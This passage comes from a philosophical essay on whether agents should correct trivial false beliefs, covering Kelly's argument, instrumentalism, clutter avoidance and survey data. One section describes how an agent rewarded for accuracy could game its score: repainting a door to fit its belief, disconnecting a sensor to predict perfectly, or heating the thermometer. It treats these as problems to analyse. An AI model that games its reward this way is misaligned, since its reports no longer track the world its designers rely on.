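Lynch's view seems easier to defend if the value of a trivial truth is tiny. A weight of 0.001 on the number of specks would rarely justify counting them, but it would still make a wrong answer slightly worse than a right one. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* objects that such a small value could support only very weak reasons for belief, while people often have strong reasons for beliefs about trivial matters, such as the size of a ball of dust. Someone who measures one with a ruler has excellent reason to accept the result. The objection is persuasive because the strength of that reason depends on the ruler, while the weight is better suited to deciding whether to measure the ball at all.

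### Sosa's reply and Grimm's answer

Ernest Sosa tried to explain criticism of trivial beliefs without deciding whether trivial truths are valuable. He pointed out that people in many fields judge a performance by its aim, whatever they think of that aim. Someone can say that an assassin chose a good position, or that a player made a poor move in whist, without approving of murder or caring about whist. Sosa held that the same is true of belief, where the aim is truth. On this view, we can criticize the sloppy dust count as a bad attempt at a true belief, just as we can criticize an archer's careless shot, whether or not either aim is worthwhile.

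Grimm accepts that this covers beliefs on any topic, but thinks it leaves out the force of calling a belief unjustified. An assassin should use a rifle rather than a slingshot, but only if he is going to kill someone. By contrast, when people call a belief unjustified, they mean that the believer should reconsider it, whether or not the believer cares about truth.

Grimm supports this with the example of a man who weighs the evidence, decides that God does not exist and becomes deeply distressed. His belief is bad for his psychological comfort, so one could call it "comfort unjustified", but nobody would think he was obliged to give it up for that reason. If he had formed the belief by guessing, however, he would have to admit that he shouldn't hold it. Grimm argues that truth must therefore have a special status among the aims by which one could judge a belief, and that Sosa doesn't explain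 that status. Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, similarly objects that treating epistemic value as merely formal fails to explain why anyone should care about it.

Sosa's reply does work for a machine that nobody blames. An engineer can grade every entry in the controller's memory for accuracy without thinking that the controller has failed in a duty. But the grade alone isn't enough for the engineer to decide whether to spend an afternoon correcting the entry for the door's colour.

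Grimm's own explanation is that people depend on one another for information and can't predict what others will need to know. A fact-checker for the Wichita directory needs the 323rd entry, and someone testing a new way to remove dust may want to know how many specks are left. Grimm concludes that everyone has an obligation to be a good source of information, even on topics that bore them. He compares true belief to clean water. A man whose valet always carries plenty of water for him doesn't need the water under a bridge he is crossing, but he would be wrong to tip sludge into it, since other people may need to drink it.

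*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* objects that Grimm's proposal would create far too many obligations. It isn't wrong to crumple up a clean sheet of paper just because a stranger might conceivably need it. The handout adds that if a merely possible use is enough to create an obligation, Goldman could rescue his own view by appealing to merely possible interests. Grimm's proposal also makes the duty to correct errors depend on an agent's contact with others. The controller's display shows its stored city to anyone who asks, so the Lisbon entry could mislead a technician. A controller without a display or a network connection would not have this reason to correct the entry.

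### Clutter avoidance

Some philosophers think we should avoid trivial beliefs, even true ones. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman proposed the principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". He used it against the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from what they already believe. "It is snowing" implies "it is snowing or the moon is made of cheese", "it is snowing or the moon is made of butter", and so on without end. Nobody has the mental resources to form all these beliefs, or any use for them.

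Jane Friedman drew a more radical conclusion. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) describes her argument and disputes its starting point. Friedman calls a subject "junk" for a person at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of that person's interests. Her version of Harman's principle is that a person must not believe junk. But evidence can strongly support a junk claim, so a rule that required or even allowed people to believe whatever their evidence supports would conflict with the principle. Friedman concludes that either no genuine rule of belief depends on evidence alone, or such rules exist but a person's interests often override them. Either way, what someone should believe depends partly on what that person cares about.

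Balcerak Jackson and colleagues use an example to reject Friedman's principle. You have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You don't care what your neighbour takes to work, but while walking the dog you happen to wonder whether it will be an umbrella. The answer is obvious. Friedman's principle forbids you to accept it, but it seems absurd to criticise you for doing so.

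Friedman's defenders could say that merely asking a question gives a person an interest in the answer, so the belief about the umbrella would no longer be junk. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that the principle would then be no threat to the view that evidence alone governs belief, because it would never forbid someone considering a question from accepting the answer that the evidence supports. Reformulating the principle so that people may believe junk if they first change their interests doesn't help either, because they would have to start caring about their neighbour's umbrella before they were allowed to accept the obvious.

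A harder case for them is Friedman's example of someone who has an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. This person could form many well-supported beliefs about the people leaving Grand Central Station nearby, but would lose count. Friedman concludes that the person should not form these beliefs. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think the mistake comes earlier, when the person gets distracted by wondering whether more people are entering or leaving and then watching the doors. Once the answer is clear, accepting it takes hardly any effort.

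They therefore suggest a different rule, that people ought not to ask or consider junk questions. The rule is a recommendation, so breaking it is only a minor fault. Suppose someone has hidden directions to a large sum of money in the text of a bird trivia book. A reader who doesn't care about birds will pick up some facts about them while looking for the directions, and does nothing wrong by remembering them. But the reader shouldn't stop to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

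This rule handles the examples better than Friedman's does, because the fault lies in how the agent spends its resources. It is also consistent with Harman's point about logic, since nobody should set out to list everything that follows from the fact that it is snowing.

### Keeping a trivial false belief

Even if an agent may decline to form a belief about the colour of the door, it doesn't obviously follow that it may go on believing the door is red. If clutter avoidance applied to everything in a mind, the controller would have to delete its entry for the door, even if the entry correctly listed the door as green. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think this is too demanding. Someone who moved to a new home years ago may still remember that a burner on their old stove ran hot, and there is nothing wrong with keeping that belief, though it is no longer useful. But the belief about the burner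 is true, so the example doesn't show that keeping a false one is also acceptable.

Harman's other principles are more about keeping beliefs. Feldman (1989), reviewing *Change in View*, explains that Harman allowed people to keep a belief, even after forgetting their reasons for it, until they positively believe that those reasons are no good. Harman also held that people should add a belief only if they are interested in whether it is true, and that when they have to revise their beliefs, they should add and delete as few as possible.

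Suppose the controller learns that its entry for the door came from a photograph of another house. By Harman's standard, it must now give up the belief that the door is red. But it shouldn't add the belief that the door is green, because it has no interest in the true colour and deleting one entry is a smaller change than deleting one and adding another. On trivial matters, then, Harman's principles favour giving up a discredited belief over replacing it, though they allow the controller to keep the error until it learns about the photograph.

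Harman made an exception for conflicts that an agent can't resolve. A person who finds an inconsistency but lacks the time or ability to trace its source may keep the inconsistent beliefs, as long as he doesn't exploit the inconsistency in his reasoning. If a controller's weather log conflicts with its stored city, and it can't determine whether the sensor or the city entry is wrong, it could keep both records for now.

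Feldman thinks Harman is too lenient about keeping beliefs. If someone believes that next Sunday will be sunny but no longer has a forecast or any other reason to think so, the fact that nothing has undermined the belief does not justify it. Feldman accepts that people can forget their original evidence and still have good reason to trust their memory on a topic. He also complains that Harman never makes clear what goal his principles serve. If a boss rewarded employees for holding many trivial beliefs, they might have reason to clutter their minds, and it is unclear whether Harman would count such a reason.

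The rule against junk questions leaves trivial errors uncorrected, a consequence its proposers don't discuss. If a controller has no interest in the colour of the door, it ought not to ask whether the door is red, so it will never review the entry. But this holds only until the question comes up. If the owner mentions the green door, the controller has both the question and the answer, and the rule doesn't justify ignoring the answer.

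If an agent wants an accurate model of everything, a true belief on any subject serves its goal, so it can't dismiss any error as irrelevant. The only good reason to leave an error in place is that correcting something else would improve its model more for the same effort.

### Whether an agent must value its model separately

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a partly playful LessWrong post by lsusr, argues that a powerful agent must have the state of its world model among its goals, even though few designers would want a machine that pursued accuracy about everything for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could in principle have almost any goal. According to lsusr, the thesis fails for an agent that tries to improve the physical world, because the agent is itself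 part of that world.

The post divides such an agent into a world model, a value function and a search function. The agent updates the model to fit the world, and the search function chooses actions to make the world fit the agent's values. Because the model is part of the world, those actions can interfere with it. For example, a heating controller might warm the thermometer instead of the room because that takes less energy. Its model would then show a comfortable room while the real one stayed cold. To prevent this, lsusr argued, the agent's values must include an instruction not to break the world model.

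One commenter replied that an agent can pursue accuracy as an instrumental subgoal, because it helps with something else. An agent with a difficult goal has reason to learn about the goal's parts and whatever affects them, even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. But the commenter added that the agent must already have a world model from which it can conclude that learning more will help. A controller that is certain it is in Lisbon doesn't meet this condition for its location, because it expects no benefit from checking.

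Another commenter distinguished wanting a result from wanting a reading of it, such as wanting a room to be at 20 degrees and wanting a thermometer to show 20. An agent that wants real paperclips, not just a high count on its counting machine, and judges plans by its present model will predict that tampering with the machine produces hardly any paperclips, so it will reject that plan. Similarly, a controller that wants a warm room and knows how thermometers work will predict that warming the thermometer leaves the room cold. Neither needs an extra instruction to protect its model. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the commenter acknowledged that the suggested goal might still be missing something.

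If accuracy is only a subgoal, the controller has reason to correct its beliefs about the weather and the boiler but not about the door. An agent that valued accuracy as a separate goal would have some reason to correct all of them. But lsusr's argument doesn't show that an agent needs such a broad goal. An agent could protect its model from serious damage while leaving thousands of small errors in it, such as the wrong colour for the door.

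### When accuracy itself is the target

An agent rewarded for accuracy can also raise its score by changing the world to fit its beliefs. If the controller wrongly believes that the front door is red, it could order red paint. In lsusr's version, a world model much cleverer than the search function would deceive it into making the model's false predictions come true. Commenters objected that this treats parts of one agent as rival agents, and that a model capable of such a plot would need a second planner inside it. But an ordinary planner would order the paint without any such plot if accuracy were its only goal and repainting the door took less effort than finding out its true color.

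Another way is to shut out information. Suppose a designer rewards the controller for predicting the next reading of its outdoor sensor, and its predictions are usually about 2 degrees off. If it disconnects the sensor and the reading stays at zero, it can predict zero every hour and never be wrong. It then earns the full reward, although it knows less about the weather than before. *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* compares a predictor that cuts off its inputs to a meditating yogi. Like James's thinker who believes nothing, the controller avoids error by giving up the aim of learning what is true.

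As a remedy, lsusr suggests rewarding the agent for seeking new and surprising inputs, especially after a period of inactivity. This would give the controller a reason to reconnect its sensor. But surprise is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. Static from a radio tuned between stations is unpredictable, so an agent that wanted only novelty could listen to it forever.

The weighted Brier score avoids the problem of the disconnected sensor if the designer fixes the questions in advance and has an independent source for the answers. A controller that must give a probability that tonight will be cold gains nothing by disconnecting its sensor, because the designer will check another thermometer. The controller could still order the red paint, unless the designer asked what colour the door had been the day before.

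## Does evidence bind an agent on matters it does not care about?

Few agents have an accurate model of the world as their goal. People hold thousands of beliefs on subjects that don't interest them, and they sometimes come across evidence against one of these without looking for it. Suppose Otto believes that Delaware's state beverage is orange juice, because he once read about Florida and mixed up the two states. He has no connection with Delaware and doesn't care what its state beverage is. Then a friend he knows to be reliable tells him that it is milk. Otto can keep his belief, drop it and have no opinion, or accept that it is milk.

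Looking up the answer would have made no sense for Otto, since knowing it couldn't have changed anything he does. But he has now received the evidence without any effort, and accepting it would take hardly any. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept it, because they disagree about why anyone should believe what the evidence supports.

### Instrumentalism and intrinsicalism

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that reasons to believe something depend on the aims that believing it would serve. A patient who wants to get well has reason to follow the evidence about a medicine, because a true belief will help her choose the right treatment. According to the rival view, intrinsicalism, people ought to follow the evidence whatever their aims, and nothing more basic explains why. Many philosophers think of moral duties in a similar way.

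Since Quine, instrumentalism has attracted philosophers who want their theories to fit with natural science, because whether a means leads to an end is an ordinary factual question. It would also let one theory cover both reasons for belief and reasons for action. Steglich-Petersen, in *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, adds that it is hard to see why we should care about rules of belief unconnected to anything else we care about. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* compares this with the question of why anyone should be moral. One can answer that moral people generally do others good, which is itself a moral reason. It is much less clear what a purely epistemic reason to want true beliefs would be.

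Cowie's *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (2014) concedes that arguments from science and motivation don't persuade opponents, and offers another. Believing what the evidence supports is useful in practice, and there are also reasons to do it. If those reasons had nothing to do with usefulness, as intrinsicalists hold, it would be an embarrassing coincidence that doing it is also useful. Cowie concludes that only instrumentalists can avoid this coincidence. But there seems to be a reason without usefulness in cases like Otto's, where following the evidence doesn't help him and many people would still say that he should.

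### Kelly's argument

When people offer each other evidence, they don't first ask whether a true belief would serve the other person's aims. Otto's friend didn't. An instrumentalist can reply that there is no need to ask, because nearly everyone wants true beliefs, just as nearly everyone wants to be happy. In 2003 Thomas Kelly argued that this reply fails because nobody wants the truth about everything. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, describe the debate he started as still going strong more than twenty years later. His argument runs roughly as follows:

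1. If instrumentalism is true, a person has a reason to believe something only if believing it would serve one of that person's aims.
2. On many subjects, a person has no aim that a true belief would serve or a false one would frustrate.
3. Someone who comes across strong evidence on such a subject still has a strong reason to believe what it supports.
4. Some reasons for belief therefore don't depend on the believer's aims, and instrumentalism is false.

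Kelly's examples include whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed and whether Hubert Humphrey, a former US vice-president, was an only child. He said he did not even prefer true beliefs on these subjects to false ones. Yet if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have the same reasons to believe it as if he had looked for the answer. Philosophers call this situation epistemic indifference.

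In another of his cases, Kelly is about to watch a suspense film when someone gives away the ending. He wants to avoid knowing how the film ends, so a true belief about the ending would frustrate his aim. He still seems to have good reason to believe what he has just heard.

One of the quick replies *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* considers is that Kelly does want the truth in all these cases, but sometimes wants something else more. This might work for the film, where he could want both the truth and the suspense. It doesn't explain why he seems not to care about Russell's handedness, because he has no competing aim there.

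A second reply is that belief aims at truth, so anyone who has a belief acquires that aim. Kelly answered that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone who has a heart has the aim of having one that pumps blood. The handout adds that the reply doesn't cover someone who has no belief yet about Russell's handedness. This second objection doesn't apply to Otto, who already has a belief about Delaware. Kelly's heart comparison still applies, since an aim that belongs to Otto's belief may not be an aim of his.

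Kelly holds that even though Otto doesn't care what the beverage is, he has a strong reason to believe it is milk and is irrational if he goes on believing it is orange juice.

Sharadin (2018), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, states the difficulty more generally. Interests differ from person to person, so if the reason to follow evidence depended on them, we would have no grounds to expect everyone to have it. He finds two of the instrumentalists' existing strategies inadequate but proposes another on their behalf. Mark Schroeder replies to Kelly that an error about a trivial matter can spread to important ones. In the other main replies, philosophers look for either an aim that Kelly overlooked or a benefit that doesn't depend on any particular aim.

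### Aims the agent ought to have

Many philosophers now reject Kelly's assumption that having a goal is enough to give someone a reason to pursue it. Wanting to burn down a neighbour's house, for example, doesn't give someone a reason to take the necessary steps. Cowie and Steglich-Petersen therefore hold that reasons for belief depend on the aims a person should have, not the aims they happen to have. Even if a gardener doesn't care whether a chemical lawn treatment harms the environment, he ought to find out before he sprays it, so evidence that it is harmful gives him a reason to believe that it is.

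In *Instrumental reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper use a principle of transmission to explain how evidence can give someone a reason to believe something. If someone has reason to pursue an aim, they have reason to take any action that has some chance of helping to achieve it. The reason is stronger the more important the aim is and the more likely the action is to succeed. Suppose you are thinking of giving your niece a rubber duck that may contain harmful chemicals. You have good reason to want the truth about the duck, so you have reason to look for evidence. If the evidence indicates that the duck is harmful, you also have reason to believe that it is, because a true belief is what you were aiming at. The stronger the evidence, the stronger this reason is.

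The theory no longer rests only on facts about what people want, so it loses much of instrumentalism's appeal to philosophers who want their theories to fit with science. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept this loss. Steglich-Petersen himself raises a more direct objection, that it is hard to see why anyone ought to care how many specks of dust are on a desk. Nor does anyone have a duty to find out Delaware's official beverage. Someone about to watch a suspense film even seems to have good reason not to want to know the ending. If reasons for belief depend on the aims people ought to have, Otto still has no reason to believe that the beverage is milk.

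### Permission without requirement

Steglich-Petersen accepts this result and rejects Kelly's third premise instead. He contrasts two rules:

Requirement: you ought to believe something if and only if you have adequate evidence for it.

Permission: you may believe something if and only if you have adequate evidence for it.

The first rule would require believing far too much, because evidence for any claim also supports the endless trivial consequences that Harman warned against collecting. Steglich-Petersen adds that nobody ought to believe even as many of them as possible. The second rule only permits belief in what the evidence supports, so a person may ignore these consequences. Someone who spent the day forming such beliefs could still be irrational for other reasons.

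An intrinsicalist might compromise by saying that evidence always provides some reason for belief, but only a weak one on trivial matters. Steglich-Petersen objects that the evidence about a trivial matter can be just as strong as the evidence about an important one. Something other than evidence must therefore make the reason weaker, such as how much the matter affects people's lives. Philosophers who think that only evidence counts can't easily accept that.

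Another objection, from Conor McHugh, is that evidence often moves people to form beliefs, which mere permission would not explain. Permission to park, for example, gives nobody a reason to park. Steglich-Petersen answers that evidence does more than permit a belief when there is also a reason to want the truth, as with the lawn treatment.

Kelly's examples are about people who have no belief on a subject and then encounter evidence. The permission rule is lenient towards them, but it is much stricter with someone who already has a false belief, because it allows a belief only when there is adequate evidence for it. Otto had little evidence except a confused memory, and his friend's word now outweighs that. The rule therefore forbids him to go on believing that the beverage is orange juice. It allows him to believe that it is milk, but he may also have no opinion. An agent can thus have a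 duty to give up a false belief without a duty to replace it with a true one.

Steglich-Petersen also has to explain why an instrumentalist should accept the permission rule. He starts from a requirement of coherence: a person who has an aim and believes that some means is necessary for it must either take the means or give up the aim. Applied to belief, this becomes:

Ensure that, if you believe something with the aim of having the truth about it, you base your belief on adequate evidence.

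The two rules differ only when someone believes something without adequate evidence and isn't aiming at the truth about it. Otto isn't trying to know the truth about Delaware, so he can ignore his friend and still comply with one of them.

To close this gap, Steglich-Petersen appeals to a weaker sense in which beliefs aim at truth. Evolution selected the mechanisms that regulate human belief because they tend to produce true beliefs. If Otto keeps his belief about orange juice, those mechanisms have failed to do what they were selected for, so something has gone wrong even though he doesn't care. Steglich-Petersen thinks this wrong is insignificant and that everybody commits it most of the time. We wouldn't blame Otto, though we might worry about his mind if he formed most of his beliefs this way.

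This explains why Otto's belief is faulty, but a malfunction in one of his mental mechanisms gives him no obvious reason to do anything about it, any more than a harmless irregularity in his heartbeat would. Kelly, by contrast, thought that the evidence gives an indifferent person exactly as strong a reason as an interested one. Readers who agree with Kelly will find Steglich-Petersen's idea of a minor wrong too weak, though it may seem about right to those who think that errors about Delaware hardly matter.

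### Aims of the agent's group

Michelle Dyke proposed that the relevant aims belong to a person's social group. As Müller and Díaz summarise her view, a group that wants knowledge adopts standards of belief that guide its members towards the group's aims. Members then have reason to believe whatever those standards call for, even if they don't share the aims. Otto lives among people who depend on one another for information, and their standards presumably call for accepting a reliable friend's word, so he should believe that the beverage is milk. Grimm also appealed to what other people need to know, but Dyke derives the reason from the group's standards.

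It is hard to explain why the group's aims should have any authority over someone who doesn't care about them. *Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) asks whether theories of this kind can explain the unconditional authority of rules of belief. A critic can also apply Kelly's argument to the group. If Otto's neighbours care as little about Delaware as he does, a true belief about its official beverage serves none of their aims either. Dyke can answer that a group does better with one general standard than with separate standards for every subject. But some groups would reach their aims more easily if their members ignored certain evidence. A sect whose main aim is to stay together, for example, might have a standard against believing reports of its leader's crimes. If reasons for belief come from a group's aims, the sect's members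 seem to have a reason to reject good evidence.

Dyke can restrict her account to groups that aim at knowledge and the standards that serve this aim. This avoids the worst consequences, but if a member of the sect reads a convincing report, some other group must then supply the reason to believe it.

In a later paper, *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, Dyke (2024) argues that most forms of instrumentalism face a problem because people are sometimes right to blame one another for what they believe. Someone who uses poor means to reach a private goal may be foolish, but other people seldom have grounds to blame them. Yet if Otto ignored his friend's word and then told a class of Delaware schoolchildren that their state beverage was orange juice, their teacher could reasonably blame him, whatever his own goals were.

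### The usefulness of following evidence in general

Hilary Kornblith replies that anyone who wants anything at all needs a reliable way of forming beliefs. Suppose someone is choosing between two toasters. To choose well, she has to work out what would happen if she bought each one, decide how much she values each result and do some arithmetic. If her way of forming beliefs produces true ones, she will find out which toaster serves her interests better, and this holds whatever those interests are.

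Kornblith's argument explains well why Otto should be the kind of person who listens to reliable friends. It is less clear that it gives him a reason to change his belief about Delaware, because a policy can be useful in general without being useful every time. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, makes this point about the related argument that people must avoid error because they pass their beliefs on to others. He compares that argument to the ethical theory that people should follow the rules that generally do the most good. Such rules may be good rough guides, but the considerations in their favour give nobody a reason to follow them in cases where those considerations don't apply.

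Kornblith's defenders answer on practical grounds that people don't decide belief by belief whether to respond to evidence. When Otto hears his friend, he comes to think that the beverage is milk unless something interferes. To keep his old belief, he would need a habit of checking whether a subject matters to him before he let evidence affect him. That habit would take more effort than accepting the answer, and he would sometimes misjudge what matters. The seaweed farmers made this mistake when they thought that pod size wasn't worth tracking, and they lost income as a result.

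But this answer depends on how the agent works. The designer of a heating controller can decide which entries the program compares with its sensor readings, and leaving one out takes no effort. General usefulness gives Otto a better reason to accept correction than it gives the controller.

### Two surveys

Kelly's third premise rests on a judgment that he expected his readers to share. Müller and Díaz tested whether people without philosophical training share it. They ran two studies, with 189 and 301 participants, each of whom read one of three short stories:

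- Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware. A friend she knows to be very reliable has become obsessed with the state, and he grabs her by the shoulders to tell her that it is milk.
- Francine takes a detour through a park to see the spring flowers. A sign on an old tree says that a family called Wagner gave it to the city. She has no interest in where the park's trees came from and walks on.
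- Romy doesn't care what the 323rd entry in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, is. In the street she overhears a stranger with a directory claim to have won a bet because the entry is Alfred Jules Ayer, and the other person agrees.

The participants first marked four statements about the character as true or false. These statements covered the conditions that Kelly's argument depends on. The table shows how many participants disagreed with Kelly about each statement.

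| Statement about the character | Kelly's answer | Disagreed, first study (of 189) | Disagreed, second study (of 301) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is interested in finding out the truth about the matter | False | 13 | 20 |
| She prefers true beliefs about it to false ones | False | 69 | 106 |
| She has other goals that a true belief would promote | False | 24 | 61 |
| She has access to reliable information about it | True | 50 | 65 |
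| At least one of the above | | 109 | 174 |

In both studies, about 58 per cent of participants rejected at least one of the conditions. More than a third thought that the character preferred true beliefs to false ones, although the stories describe her as uninterested in the subject. Indifference as complete as Kelly describes may be rarer than philosophers assume, or at least harder to imagine. If Otto would rather not be wrong about Delaware once the subject has come up, even an ordinary instrumentalist can say that Otto has some reason to change his mind.

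The participants then rated their agreement with further statements from 1 to 7. Some expressed Kelly's verdict, such as that the character ought to believe what she has learned, and others gave possible explanations for it. In the first study, the statement representing aims one should have was that the character should prefer to believe in line with the available information, even if she doesn't. The one representing the group reply was that it is valuable for members of a community to be able to trust each other's testimony. Two concerned the general usefulness of following evidence and the risk that one false belief leads to others. The last was the intrinsicalist claim that she ought to follow the information whatever anyone's interests are.

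For this analysis, Müller and Díaz excluded anyone who had disagreed with Kelly about the character's interest, preference or information. They kept participants who thought the character had other goals, because many instrumentalists think so too and excluding these participants could have biased the result. In both studies, the remaining participants tended to agree that the character ought to believe what she had learned, whichever story they had read.

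In the first study, people who agreed more strongly with this verdict also agreed more strongly with the statements about aims one should have, about the group and about an unconditional duty. Müller and Díaz found no significant link of this kind for the two statements about harmful consequences. When they considered all the statements together, only the one about aims one should have still predicted agreement with the verdict.

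The researchers reworded several statements for the second study because the original group statement was about trusting testimony, which is not quite the same as following evidence, and the intrinsicalist statement was too similar to the one about aims. The new aims statement was that the character should develop a preference for believing in line with the available information. The verdict was again linked to this statement and to the intrinsicalist one, but not to the group statement. Again, only the aims statement predicted the verdict once they controlled for the others.

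Müller and Díaz think the results favour instrumentalists who appeal to the aims people should have, but they urge caution. Some participants may have rejected Kelly's conditions because the stories were complicated or they paid little attention. The statements were too general to separate different versions of each theory, and the studies didn't cover cases like the unwanted film ending. The results also don't show what practical reason participants thought Nancy had to care about Delaware.

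Müller and Díaz also acknowledge that participants may have thought the character should develop the preference simply because everyone has a basic duty to follow evidence. In that case, their answers would support intrinsicalism. The researchers consider this less likely, because participants agreed less with the statement of that duty, and their answers to the two statements were only moderately correlated. But the problem seems serious, because someone who thinks Nancy ought to believe what her friend tells her will naturally also think she should prefer to believe it, whatever the explanation. The second judgment almost restates the first, so the link between them is weak evidence for any theory.

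None of the three characters starts with a false belief, either. Participants might well judge Otto more harshly than Nancy, since he would be keeping a false belief, while she could only fail to learn something.

### Whether there is anything wrong with a harmless error

Papineau thinks Otto may do nothing wrong. He accepts that people often ought to have true beliefs, but only for the same kinds of reasons that apply to other activities. A doctor has a moral duty to know how to cure diseases, and a football fan who wants to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing has a personal reason to get the fixtures right. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief when no moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value is at stake, such as one about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria or the number of blades of grass on his lawn.

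He thinks arguments like Grimm's, which appeal to what other people may need to know, don't cover people who are certain to keep a belief to themselves because they have sworn secrecy or are marooned for life on a desert island. If Otto were marooned there, he could go on holding his belief about orange juice without doing anything wrong. At home, he would have to consider whether anyone might ask him about it.

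People would still call his belief unjustified. Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the best one. Moving your queen may be your best move, but if you don't care about winning and your victory would badly upset your opponent, it doesn't follow that you ought to move it. Calling a move "best" assumes that winning is worthwhile, and calling a belief "unjustified" similarly assumes that avoiding error is. Grimm had argued that when people call a belief unjustified, they mean that the believer should reconsider it. Papineau denies that calling a belief unjustified implies this when nothing depends on the belief.

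The obvious objection to comparing belief with chess is that people can choose whether to play chess but not whether to have beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a mental state isn't a belief unless it is subject to rules about truth or evidence, so anyone who has beliefs is bound by those rules. Papineau answers that even if such rules are in some sense part of what belief is, no genuine "ought" follows. The rules of chess also determine what counts as a bishop, but they don't give a player a reason to win.

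Papineau's most difficult case is John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer but feels well and is confident he is healthy, so he doesn't take a simple test, which spares him a great deal of distress. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong, as long as skipping the test makes no practical difference to anybody. He challenges his opponents to say how bad an error would have to be, purely as an error, to outweigh the distress of discovering it. If they can't compare the two, he doubts that the supposed fault has any bearing on what John ought to do.

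Intrinsicalists can accept part of this. Kelly's standard concerns how people respond to the evidence they have, so it doesn't require John to take the test, but it does require him to be less confident that he is well, given his family history. The two views conflict most sharply if a clinic sends John a positive result by mistake and he reads it. On Kelly's view, he then has overwhelming reason to believe he is ill, whereas on Papineau's it would be better for him to go on believing he is well, if he could manage it and nobody else were affected.

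Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that a rule against false beliefs can't guide people, because they must already have an opinion about what is true before they can apply it. If Otto applies the rule "don't believe what is false", he will conclude that he is already following it, since he thinks that the beverage is orange juice. Papineau replies that the rule can still guide him indirectly, toward reliable methods such as considering alternatives or consulting experts, which he can use without already knowing the answer. So even if an agent's ultimate aim is to avoid error, it can discover its own errors only by attending to evidence.

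### False beliefs that do their job

Nolfi (2020), in *Epistemically flawless false beliefs*, agrees with intrinsicalists that the standards for belief come from what belief is, but denies that belief fundamentally aims at truth. She starts from Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps and from research in cognitive science that treats the mind mainly as a means of controlling action. An engineer can understand a flashlight's wiring and reflector only by knowing that it is meant to produce portable light. Nolfi thinks we should likewise understand belief by its distinctive contribution to action. On her view, a belief is good as a belief if it is well suited to make that contribution.

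A false belief usually serves the purpose of belief badly, as it did for the family in the cold house. But Nolfi argues that a false belief may sometimes serve that purpose better than a true one on the same subject, and that such a belief has no epistemic defect. Suppose people judge cliffs to be higher than they are, and so keep further from the edge. If accurate judgments would lead more of them to fall, the false ones may serve the purpose better.

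Critics might say that Nolfi has changed the subject from whether beliefs are good as beliefs to whether they are useful. She replies that her standard doesn't depend on what a particular believer wants. It comes from the function that all beliefs share, and from how minds with human abilities and limits work in their normal surroundings. Wishful thinking would not automatically meet this standard just because it made someone rich. The reply shows that she hasn't simply replaced evidence with self-interest, but a philosopher who thinks epistemic standards are about truth by definition will still regard hers as a different kind of standard. Nolfi says that such a reader can at least accept it as a coherent alternative way to evaluate beliefs.

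The false belief in the cliff example is also useful only to people who can't or don't adjust their behaviour separately from their judgment of the height. A hiker who knows the true height can still decide to stay three metres from the edge. Similarly, the forecast controller that was wrong about both the weather and the walls kept the room at 20 degrees, but a better design would have done so without either error.

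If someone measures the cliff with a rope and finds it much lower than it looks, Kelly's view requires everyone who sees the measurement to correct their estimate. But on Nolfi's account, a mind that still keeps the exaggerated estimate might be working as it should.

Otto's belief is different because it doesn't guide any of his actions, so its being false doesn't help him. If the subject came up in a quiz, believing that the beverage was milk would serve him better. Nolfi's argument therefore doesn't excuse him for ignoring his friend, while Papineau would excuse him precisely because the belief doesn't guide his actions.

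## Do false beliefs about unimportant matters stay isolated?

Otto's mistake about Delaware is harmless only while it doesn't affect his other beliefs. Mark Schroeder argued in 2007 that nobody can count on this, in reply to Kelly's cases of evidence on subjects that nobody cares about. In Schroeder's example, Mary wants new shoes and is wrong about how many moons Jupiter has. That error might lead to others, and one of those might make it harder for her to get the shoes. Her wish for shoes therefore gives her a reason to be right about Jupiter, and the same argument would work for any other wish or subject.

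Schroeder assumes that beliefs are so closely connected that changing any one can change the others, a view philosophers call holism. He also assumes that even the slightest chance of serving an aim creates a reason. Such a reason could be extremely weak, and an agent needs to know its strength to decide whether to correct an error.

### From Jupiter to the shoes

Suppose Mary believes that Jupiter has 12 moons because she read it in a children's book printed in 1970. Astronomers now know of more than 90. In a charity shop, she finds an old almanac that also lists 12, and she concludes that the almanac is accurate. She therefore trusts its table of European shoe sizes and uses it to work out that she takes a 39. She orders a pair in that size, but they don't fit because the maker uses different sizes.

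If each of these three inferences has a probability of 0.1 of passing the error on, the chance that it reaches the shoes is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Suppose returning the shoes would cost Mary 20 euros in postage and time. Her error about Jupiter then costs her 2 cents on average. Looking up the number of moons takes a minute, which is worth 20 cents if she values her time at 12 euros an hour. She has a reason to look it up, but the cost is ten times the benefit. If a friend happens to tell her the right number, accepting it takes about a second, worth a third of a cent, so the same weak reason is enough to justify listening.

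The estimate depends heavily on the guess of 0.1. If each inference passed on the error half the time, the error would reach the shoes one time in eight and cost 2.50 euros on average. At 0.01, the chance would be one in a million. The three probabilities may also be linked. Suppose Mary is equally likely to be a careful thinker, who never passes on an error, or a careless one, who does so with probability 0.2 at every inference. The first inference still has a 0.1 chance of passing on the error, but the chance that it reaches the shoes is half of 0.008, or 0.004.

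### Beliefs that feed many others

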